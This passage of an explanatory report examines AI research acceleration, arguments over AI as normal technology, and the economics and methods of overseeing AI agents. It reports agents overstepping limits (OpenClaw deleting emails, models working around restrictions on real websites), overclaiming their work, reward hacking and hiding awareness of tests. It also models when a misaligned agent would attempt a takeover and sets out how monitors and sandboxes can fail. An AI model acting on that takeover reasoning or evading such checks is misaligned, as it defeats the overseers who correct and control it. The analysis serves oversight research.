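METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, and it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. It offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

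METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could still believe that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

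The redactions limit how far outsiders can check this. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's independence gives the conclusion some weight. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free tokens. The result was also unexpected, since Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't anticipated substantial acceleration.

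METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling implies AI is speeding up human researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra is a researcher at METR who didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

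Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods, and AI researchers mainly improve the methods. If a share c of earlier progress came from growing training compute, which keeps growing at its old rate, then making overall progress k times as fast requires methods to improve

(k − c) / (1 − c)

times as fast. With k = 2, this gives 2.5 if compute supplied a third of earlier progress and 3 if it supplied half, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. She then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and causes of the acceleration are uncertain.

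Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra assumes a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiments)

If the experiments stayed the same, researchers would have to do four times as much work to make discoveries twice as fast, and nine times as much to make them three times as fast. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speed-up grows over time. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that the speed-up required today is about tenfold. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which would help more than hiring nine colleagues who would all need coordinating. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, but people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence.

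If such researchers build better AI, which speeds them up further, the process could compound. Cotra says that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but she does not present this as a forecast.

The conclusion depends on both the data and the formula. With the estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a speed-up of only about 2.6 to 3.2, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The formula also lets thinking replace experiments without limit. Under it, researchers who did 10,000 times as much work with the same experiments would make discoveries 100 times as fast. But when two explanations fit all the existing results, researchers have to run a new experiment. In a model that required a minimum number of experiments per discovery, more thinking alone would eventually stop speeding up research.

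METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against a near-term ceiling. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how strong that evidence is.

A broader objection is that the acceleration was measured on an index made up mostly of tasks with clear answers. To hide from its developers for months, an agent would need accurate beliefs about people, reliable coordination between copies and good judgment about actions it couldn't test. The index may be a poor guide to those abilities, especially since benchmark forecasts have far exceeded what agents do on companies' internal work.

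### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that fast progress in laboratories will transform the world equally fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which allows for enormous effects. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They contrast this with treating AI as something like a separate species.

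They expect the effects to unfold over decades because people have to change how they work before a new capability makes much difference. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan's example that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. The journalist Derek Thompson adds that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs seemed open to automation.

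In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected when people moved towards their view merely because GPT-5 had disappointed them. They argue that if a single product can change someone's view of where AI is going, that person's evidence was weak to begin with. By the same reasoning, one impressive model shouldn't refute their view. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, wouldn't be an exception to slow adoption. These statements predate METR's November finding, but they contain a reply to it, since a laboratory could improve its models twice as fast while hospitals and courts adopt them no faster.

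*AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience, the ability of a society to absorb and recover from failures, over attempts to keep AI in a few hands. It argues that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power, and that a failure at one of them could affect everyone. Its account of control includes audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on what each system may access, and so goes well beyond aligning a model or putting a person in charge of every decision. In slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that there is work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks, "but we're on track".

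*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, grants that the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It argues that the more important question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A separate objection, that an agent can do harm before society adopts it, bears most directly on catastrophe. AI companies are the earliest users of their own models, and the agents in the July incidents reached strangers' computers directly over the internet. Slow adoption protects a hospital's own decisions, but an agent elsewhere can still attack the hospital.

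Resilience also helps only with harm that people can recover from. It makes sense for a stolen database or a failed bank, but after a permanent loss of control, nobody could apply what they had learned. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that drastic restrictions have their own downsides if superintelligence never arrives. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much to give up for protection against an outcome that one side thinks is unlikely.

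### Safety from many bounded agents

Developers can also limit agents on purpose. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many specialised services, each with a bounded task, instead of from one general agent with goals in the wider world. In a company, one agent might prepare payments, another might compare them with invoices, and a third might send the money but be unable to choose who receives it. No single agent would have enough information or access to steal much.

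The arithmetic looks attractive. If four agents check an action and each independently misses a fault 20% of the time, all four miss it only 0.16% of the time. But agents built on the same model often share blind spots. If a share c of faults is invisible to all of them, and each agent misses any other fault with probability q, then n agents all miss a fault with probability

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

With c = 5%, four agents miss about 5.2% of faults, and adding a hundred more would barely help.

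Dividing the work can also mean that no one sees the whole task. Shen and colleagues found that agents given a narrow part of a task tended to overlook ethical constraints on the rest, so individually harmless steps could add up to a harmful plan. Owners also have a commercial reason to remove the limits, because an agent with broad access can finish jobs that a restricted one has to hand over. Bounded agents are thus a plausible protection as long as their makers use different models and keep the limits in place, but neither happens by default.

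### A bid for power that comes too early

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have long warned of a misaligned AI that behaves well while it is weak and strikes only when it is sure to win, leaving people with no useful warning. Other writers, mostly on AI safety forums, have argued that an early system might strike too soon because it misjudges its chances or expects to run out of time.

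A simple model separates these two reasons. Suppose an agent thinks it would succeed with probability p now and with probability r if it waited, and that it expects to survive with its goal intact with probability s. It prefers to act now if

p > s · r

Developers replace models every few months, and further training could change an agent's goal, so s may be well below 100%. If r is 90% and s is 40%, waiting gives a 36% chance of success. An agent with a 5% chance of succeeding today will wait if it judges that chance correctly, but if it believes the chance is 50%, it will act and almost certainly fail. If s is only 5%, waiting gives a 4.5% chance, so even an agent that judges its chances correctly will act. Faster progress could add to the pressure to act by shortening the time before a successor replaces each model.

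A takeover attempt also makes sense for an agent only if it expects to gain more than it would by never trying. An agent that expects to get 60% of what it wants by working with people, trading or arguing for its interests has no reason to gamble on a 50% chance of power. Many misaligned goals may be largely achievable in these ways, which is a good reason not to treat a takeover attempt as the default.

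When many agents consider an attempt, the first to act are likely to be those that most overestimate their chances, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. If 1,000 agents each had a 5% chance of success, and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm of the odds, about nine would put their chances above 36%, more than seven times the true figure. Copies of one model wouldn't err independently, so perhaps none would act or a great many would act together. A careful agent could also lower its estimate to allow for the effect, as an experienced bidder does at an auction.

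The strongest argument against expecting premature takeover attempts is that judging one's chances may be easier than taking over the world. If agents learn to hide their goals and assess their own strength before they become dangerous, they will all wait, and the first attempt anyone sees will succeed. There may also be only a narrow range of ability in which an agent can do frightening damage but is still foolish enough to fail.

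Evidence on calibration counts somewhat against this, because agents' knowledge of their own limits has lagged behind their other abilities. In the job experiment by Barkan and colleagues, some models became more cautious after losing money, but an agent that fails to seize power is unlikely to get as many chances to learn from failure. Still, these results come from short tasks with no opponent, and nobody has measured how agents judge their chances in a long conflict with people.

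### Warning or disaster

A failed attempt to seize power could be valuable if people noticed it, understood it and acted on it. Partial warnings have already had some effect. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026. Several prominent people in the industry then called for slower development. A visible attempt would presumably have a larger effect, since legislators find it easier to respond to an event than to a forecast.

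But the incidents also show how a warning can fail. Anthropic didn't notice its own incidents for months, and at first described them as mainly operational mistakes. A company could explain away a clumsy attempt in the same way, or train the next model until that behaviour disappears. If the training removes rash attempts but not the goal behind them, the remaining models will be the ones that wait for a better opportunity. People might also conclude from one AI's failure that no AI could succeed.

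An agent that tries to take control and fails can still do serious damage. One that disables hospitals and power stations to keep people from shutting it down may kill thousands even though it loses in the end. Human leaders have started wars they had no realistic chance of winning, and the other side suffered too. Overconfidence makes an agent more willing to make such an attempt, even though it also makes success less likely. Nobody should therefore assume that a failed attempt will do little damage, or allow one in order to learn from it.

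### Where evidence could settle the disagreement

How fast experimentation limits fall is central to the dispute between Cotra and those who see AI as normal technology. The TasteVal results give some support to both sides, because the leading models' efficiency with experiments has grown much faster than the final improvement they achieve. A company could test Cotra's assumption by holding compute for experiments constant for some months and measuring whether its methods kept improving at the faster rate. Some relevant evidence is already in the material Anthropic redacted.

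Progress inside laboratories and adoption outside them can also happen at different speeds, so both sides could be right about their own subject. The risk of catastrophe depends on how much an agent can do without anyone outside the laboratory adopting it. Researchers could measure this in exercises on closed networks by giving agents realistic access and recording how long they can act before defenders notice.

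The accident view still lacks a measurement of whether an agent's harmful actions serve a common purpose. Researchers could collect many failed runs, record what the agent was trying to achieve in each, and check whether the plans from separate runs would help or obstruct one another.

Calibration is the hardest of these facts to classify as good or bad news. If newer agents judged their chances of success accurately, they would be safer to trust with ordinary work because they would know when to ask for help. But a misaligned agent with the same skill would make fewer rash attempts and be better at choosing when to act. Forecasting tests therefore need to be paired with tests of agents' goals, which are much less developed. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

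## Oversight: fitting the check to the kind of failure

Oversight is any check by people or machines that can correct, stop or refuse an agent's action. Suppose an agent has finished a change to a company's software and wants to install it. The company gains 100 if the change works and loses 200 if it fails. The agent puts its chance of success at 77%, so installing the change seems to be worth

0.77 × 100 − 0.23 × 200 = +31

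But the agent has succeeded on only 22% of similar tasks. At that rate, installing the change is worth

0.22 × 100 − 0.78 × 200 = −134

The gains and losses are invented, but the percentages are Gemini 3 Pro's average prediction and actual success rate in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues.

### When a review is worth its price

Write G for the gain, L for the loss and p for the real chance of success. Acting without a check is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L), or two thirds in this example. Now suppose a reviewer catches a share d of the bad changes, wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones and charges c per review. If a rejected change neither earns nor costs anything, acting with review is worth

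p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

The company should pay for the review if this is more than it would get either by acting unchecked or by turning the change down, which yields zero. A perfect reviewer's check (d = 1, f = 0) is worth at most the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L.

| Real chance of success | Value of acting unchecked | Most that a perfect review is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | −134 | 22 |
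| 50% | −50 | 50 |
| 67% | 0 | 67 |
| 77% | +31 | 46 |
| 95% | +85 | 10 |

Overconfidence can lead a company to buy too much review as well as too little. If a perfect review costs 30, a company that believes the 77% figure will buy it and lose an average of 8 per task, though declining the task would cost nothing. If the review costs 60, the company will skip it, install the change and lose an average of 134.

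Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the agent succeeds 22% of the time, a reviewer who rejects one good change in ten has to catch more than 87% of the bad ones. Otherwise the company does better by declining every change, even if the review is free.

### Why a corrected average doesn't find the failures

A record of past results tells the company to distrust the 77%. If it replaces every estimate with 22%, it will decline every change. Over 100 tasks it avoids a loss of 13,400, but it also gives up 22 good changes worth 2,200. To get some of that money, it has to tell good changes from bad ones. If it accepts a share a of the good ones and a share b of the bad ones, it earns

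2,200a − 15,600b

over 100 tasks. So a has to be more than seven times b.

The AI reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested fell well short of this. On average across three models, ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of being correct, and reviewers told to look for bugs gave 45% of them at least that chance. If a company with Gemini's success rate accepted every change that the bug-hunting reviewer rated at 70% or more, it would lose about 48 per task, even if the reviewer never rejected a good change. A cheaper review wouldn't help much, since the bug hunt cost only $0.52 per task and the ordinary review $0.23.

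### Matching checks to failures

A reviewer asked only to look for problems has to guess what kind to expect. The experiments in earlier sections suggest more specific checks.

| Failure | Check | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The agent's record on similar tasks | Cut GPT's average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01 | Doesn't identify which runs will fail |
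| Overclaiming | Comparison of the report with the transcript | A detailed procedure caught 87% of unfaithful claims | Evidence comes mainly from coding |
| Outdated beliefs | A fresh look just before an irreversible act | Correct clinic bookings rose from 0 to 15 out of 16 | Researchers scripted the changes |
| Misjudged budgets | Spending caps and early stopping | Would save 28–64% of the tokens used on failed runs | Calculated from replays |
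| Failed teamwork | One accountable coordinator | Claude Opus 5 got 64% of the possible value from a shared token budget, against 30% for a team | Few tests with very large teams |
| Inconsistency | Repeated runs | Averaging removed most of the variance in o4-mini's answers | Doesn't help with consistent errors |

A short track record is enough if the agent's success rate is far from the break-even point. If an agent has succeeded on 4 of 20 similar tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 8% to 42%, well below the two thirds that the company needs. But the company would need nearly 300 past tasks to tell reliably that an agent with a true success rate of 72% is above two thirds. Somebody also has to decide which tasks count as similar. At OpenAI, an agent's good record on checking training runs would have been a poor guide to how it handled complex inference code.

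Ordinary software can catch the simplest overclaims by comparing the agent's report with its activity log. If the agent reports reviewing 40 files but the log shows that it opened only 31, the claim is false. The check should start from the log because a reviewer who also reads the agent's explanations may accept them, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with the Mythos 5 transcript.

The check for outdated beliefs works best when it doesn't rely on the agent to look at the current state of things. Anthropic built such a check into auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a second AI system, called a classifier, approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that some commands can discard a programmer's unsaved changes to a project. Before the agent runs one of these commands, the classifier receives the project's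 current status, which shows what the command would destroy. When the agent is sending code somewhere, the classifier also looks up whether the destination is public or private, because a command that is routine with a private destination may leak code if the destination is public.

A spending cap works even if the agent's forecast is badly wrong, because a program outside the agent can enforce it. Early stopping depends more on the agent. Lin and colleagues calculated the savings by replaying finished runs, so their results don't show how an agent would behave if it had to predict its remaining budget while working. It might change its plan after declaring a task impossible, or avoid declaring it impossible if it learned that doing so ended the run.

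A team of agents needs one person or agent who is responsible for the joint result and can refuse a member's action. A job title alone isn't enough, since the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop granted most requests for lenient treatment. In the tests that compared coordinators with teams, the clinic teams had at most 52 agents, so it's uncertain whether one coordinator could keep track of hundreds.

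Repeated runs can help an owner decide when to escalate, which means handing a decision from the agent to a person or a stronger check. The owner could run each task three times and escalate it if the results differ. Judging from GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench, the test of everyday tasks, the owner would escalate about a quarter of the tasks if failed attempts at the same task always looked alike. Of the remaining tasks, 34% would still be wrong, compared with 37.5% of single attempts. In practice, some failed attempts would differ from one another, so the owner would notice more of them.

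None of these experiments compared a set of matched checks with one general review at the same total cost. The checks could also interfere with one another. For example, a tight spending cap might discourage an agent from taking the fresh look that would prevent a serious error.

### How well people review

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the approval rate was 97%.

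A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out how many dangerous commands reviewers miss, someone has to plant dangerous commands among the ones they review.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous permission requests by having 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. When Anthropic gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier, it blocked 89% of them, however long the session had lasted.

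The published counts also show that human review would have added little to the classifier. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Both stopped another 137. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, probably because some commands showed no obvious sign of harm.

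The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose own company's data is at stake, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people chose their own setting and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

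People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Part of the difference must be that a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to list files. Still, a person who reads one plan carefully probably has more control over the agent than one who approves 50 commands by habit.

A careful reader can also defer to the agent's opinion, a tendency known as automation bias. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If there are two options, each equally likely to be favoured, an analyst who ignores the agent will agree with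 it half the time, whichever option she prefers.

The analysts didn't necessarily choose badly, since such questions often have more than one reasonable answer. But the result is worrying for oversight, because if an agent is overconfident about its preferred method, a person working beside it may adopt the method and then approve it in good faith. Reviewers might resist this better if they wrote down their own choice before seeing the agent's. A similar trial could test this.

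### The time that reviewing takes

Careful review also takes time that people may not have. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports a study of the company's workforce by its own economists. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. One engineer compared the work to babysitting a child who sounds equally alarmed about a juice box and a cut finger.

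This comparison shows that the content of requests matters as much as their number. A person who gets 100 identical-looking messages a day can't tell which one needs ten minutes of attention. An agent could help by sending the harmful or irreversible cases separately, but only if it can recognise them. The earlier results on discrimination give some reason to doubt that it can, so the owner should also set fixed triggers, such as any payment above a certain amount.

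### How people supervise agents in practice

Many people have already stopped approving every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a February 2026 study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models. Experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate rose with experience from 5% to about 9%.

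Interruptions could rise because people learn when an agent is going wrong, or because an agent that doesn't stop to ask gives them more to interrupt. People who use a tool 750 times also differ from those who stop after ten uses, so the figures don't show how any one user changed. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's text, adds that Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so part of the trend may be users changing the settings to match preferences they already had.

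The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic concluded that people gave agents less freedom than the agents could handle. That conclusion depends heavily on how often the agents would have failed if left alone, which records of supervised sessions can't show.

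Supervisors do better when they know the subject. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic found that people mostly decided what to build and the agent decided how. It also found that people who knew the field recovered more easily from errors. So an accountant may review an agent's accounting program better than a programmer who doesn't know what the totals should be.

A person who watches an agent in order to interrupt it also needs a stop button that works. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes what happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent had followed this procedure for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and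 the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed its context. When it began deleting emails, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

### Machine reviewers and shared errors

Automated reviewers can keep up with the speed and volume of agents' work, which is why Anthropic moved routine approvals to a classifier. But a reviewer built on a model similar to the agent's can make the same mistakes in reading the evidence. The coding models tested by Kaddour and colleagues agreed on most of the forecasts they made before starting work, and the forecasts they agreed on were usually wrong.

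An agent and its reviewer can make the same error for several reasons. They may have learned the same outdated fact from similar training data. A different reviewer model helps most with this kind of error. They may also see the same incomplete record, such as one that omits a customer's cancellation of an order, and then the reviewer needs new information. Or the reviewer may accept a persuasive explanation written by the agent, in which case it needs to see the actions without the explanation.

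Outside testers can find weaknesses that the developer missed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work to see whether auto mode would catch them. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the systems it was protecting. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

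Automated monitors help only if people act on their warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that looked for faults in the tasks it used to train its models, such as tasks a model could solve only by cheating, and people had to judge each warning. By the spring of 2026, faulty tasks were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them, and reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Better detection alone wouldn't have solved this, because the staff handling the warnings had become the bottleneck.

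### Monitors that read internal activity

Most monitors check what an agent writes and does, so they have less to check when an agent reasons without writing its reasoning down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved towards work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months.

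Some of that work translates a model's internal activity into text. At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild h from the description alone. In simplified form, training reduces the error

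‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V writes the description and R rebuilds the activation. A description that leaves out something important makes the rebuilding harder, so training favours informative descriptions.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass every ordinary test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods.

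Training doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or that a person would understand correctly. A description could contain a false statement and still help the second copy rebuild the numbers. Because both copies start from the model under study, they may also share some of its blind spots. Lindsey says that Anthropic now builds monitors for its deployed models on such tools, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

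A simpler tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise one pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. Its probes detect the signal in real time. However, a probe trained on known forms of cheating may miss a new one. Goodfire also sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

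Both tools could catch an agent that claims to have read a file but internally represents that it hasn't. If an agent sincerely believes an outdated price, however, it has nothing to conceal, and a monitor would find only the same mistake. Looking up the current price is an easier and more reliable way to catch that error.

Nobody yet knows how much any monitor misses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Planting known faults, as Anthropic did with its testers, is one way to measure how much a monitor misses before relying on it.

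### Authority in stages

An owner can choose a level of oversight between approving everything an agent does and approving nothing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. An owner can then widen the agent's authority as evidence about it accumulates.

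Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026 with Nolla Health, a company whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

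The state also limited the harm an error could do. The pilot covers only topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and covers only the services in the company's proposal, which can't be changed without written approval from all parties. The company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm, so it has a financial reason to keep looking for errors after the state starts requiring fewer reviews.

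Stages like these quickly expose an agent that often fails. An agent with a 22% success rate has less than a one in 500 chance of succeeding on seven or more of its first ten tasks. Rare errors take much longer to find. If 1% of prescriptions contain a serious error, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 contain none. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding no errors in 100 patients rules out only error rates above about 3%, and finding none in 500 rules out rates above about 0.6%. These limits assume that the physician recognises every error, which the studies of approval habits give some reason to doubt.

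The weekly samples can instead reveal that something has changed, though a small sample may take weeks to do so. If 1% of prescriptions contain an error and a physician checks 20 a week, a given week's sample has only an 18% chance of including an error. Random samples work well for common errors, but rare and serious ones need targeted checks, such as a review of every patient who reports a bad reaction.

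Later patients may also differ from the first ones, so a good record with adults doesn't tell us much about how the system treats teenagers. A new version of the AI may make new mistakes, so we shouldn't automatically trust it because of the previous version's record. Acne cream is a sensible drug to learn this with because most mistakes are mild and a doctor can correct them. The same schedule would be harder to defend for a drug where a single error could kill.

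### Restrictions that don't depend on the agent

Yue's agent had a clear instruction and still broke it. SmarterArticles also reports on an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. A rule in a prompt works only if the agent remembers it, interprets it correctly and follows it. If Yue's agent had been given permission to read emails but not to delete them, it couldn't have deleted any, even if it forgot the instruction.

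After the summer's security incidents, Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for cybersecurity tests require a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and testers must verify the seal before every evaluation. A new classifier monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

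Some of the rules deal with the agent's beliefs. Testers now have to confirm that a challenge has a solution, because agents that can't reach their target tend to look for other ways in. Prompts have to tell the agent not to use the internet rather than say that it has no internet access, because the instruction still applies if the isolation fails, while the claim would be false.

These changes didn't cover everything. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude's actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

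The suspension protects outsiders even if the model is overconfident, misinformed or dishonest. But a model in a sealed environment never has to deal with a real website that changes or a real person who replies, so its test results may be a less reliable guide to its behavior in use. Letting the model read real sites but not submit anything might keep some of the realism, although even reading can cause trouble if visiting a page triggers an action.

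### Does review cancel the speed advantage?

People use agents because they are fast, so a check that makes them wait for hours could remove much of the benefit. The figures in Fortin's article show how large the delay can be. If an agent spends 80% of a session waiting for a person and an automatic check handles a share a of the requests immediately, the session can finish up to

1 / (1 − 0.8a)

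times as fast, assuming that every request causes the same delay. With a = 90%, that is about 3.6 times. Removing the person entirely would make it five times as fast, so most of the gain is available while the person still decides one request in ten.

Actual gains seem to be much smaller. Anthropic found that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who used it submitted about 25% more finished code changes. They may have been more productive to begin with, in which case the true effect is even smaller. A session that finishes sooner also doesn't free the person who has to read the result, and someone running four agents at once may be busy with the other three while one waits.

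The earlier formula indicates which requests should go to a person. If reviewers reject no good actions, a review is worth more than acting unchecked when

(1 − p) · d · L > c

Suppose each review costs $1 and catches 90% of errors. If an agent edits a draft with a 5% chance of a mistake that costs $5 to undo, a review saves about $0.23 on average, which is less than it costs. If the agent deletes customer records with a 0.1% chance of a mistake that costs $10,000, a review saves $9 on average. Someone should therefore check the deletion, even though the agent is fifty times less likely to make a mistake there.

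The objection holds for uniform approval. It is weaker against a system that lets reversible work go ahead, checks it afterwards and holds only irreversible actions for approval. Some of those actions will still take longer than the owner would like. A company that routinely sends large payments can't treat them as exceptions, so it will have to pay for good reviewers or accept the losses.

### Rules that go out of date

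Agents improve quickly, so a rule that fits this year's errors may not fit next year's. Requiring a person to approve every file edit made more sense when agents often damaged files. Once they rarely do, the rule wastes time and trains people to approve edits without reading them. Requiring an agent to check the date before quoting a price may also become unnecessary, but keeping that rule would use only a few extra tokens.

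A check that depends on an agent's weakness can fail more dangerously. Reading an agent's written reasoning works partly because the agent has to write to solve hard problems. As models learn to solve them without writing, the monitor may flag fewer problems because there is less reasoning to read, and its owner may conclude that the agent has become safer. A sandbox that no current model can escape also depends on the limits of current models, which is why Anthropic has begun asking unreleased models to try to break out of its own.

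Owners can reduce this risk by basing rules on things they measure. The rule "A person reviews any action whose expected loss exceeds the cost of the review" suits any agent, although the numbers change with each model. An expiry date also helps. Utah's agreement ends after twelve months unless the parties extend it, which gives both sides an occasion to look at the results. But a year is a long time at the present rate of progress, and a company that changes models every few months would need to measure again with each change.

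Those measurements should include the reviewer. Before handing work to a new model, a company could test it on tasks with known answers, plant some dangerous actions among the safe ones, and count how many the company's reviewers and monitors catch. If the catch rate has fallen since the last model, a longer record of trouble-free work is not a good reason to give the agent more authority.
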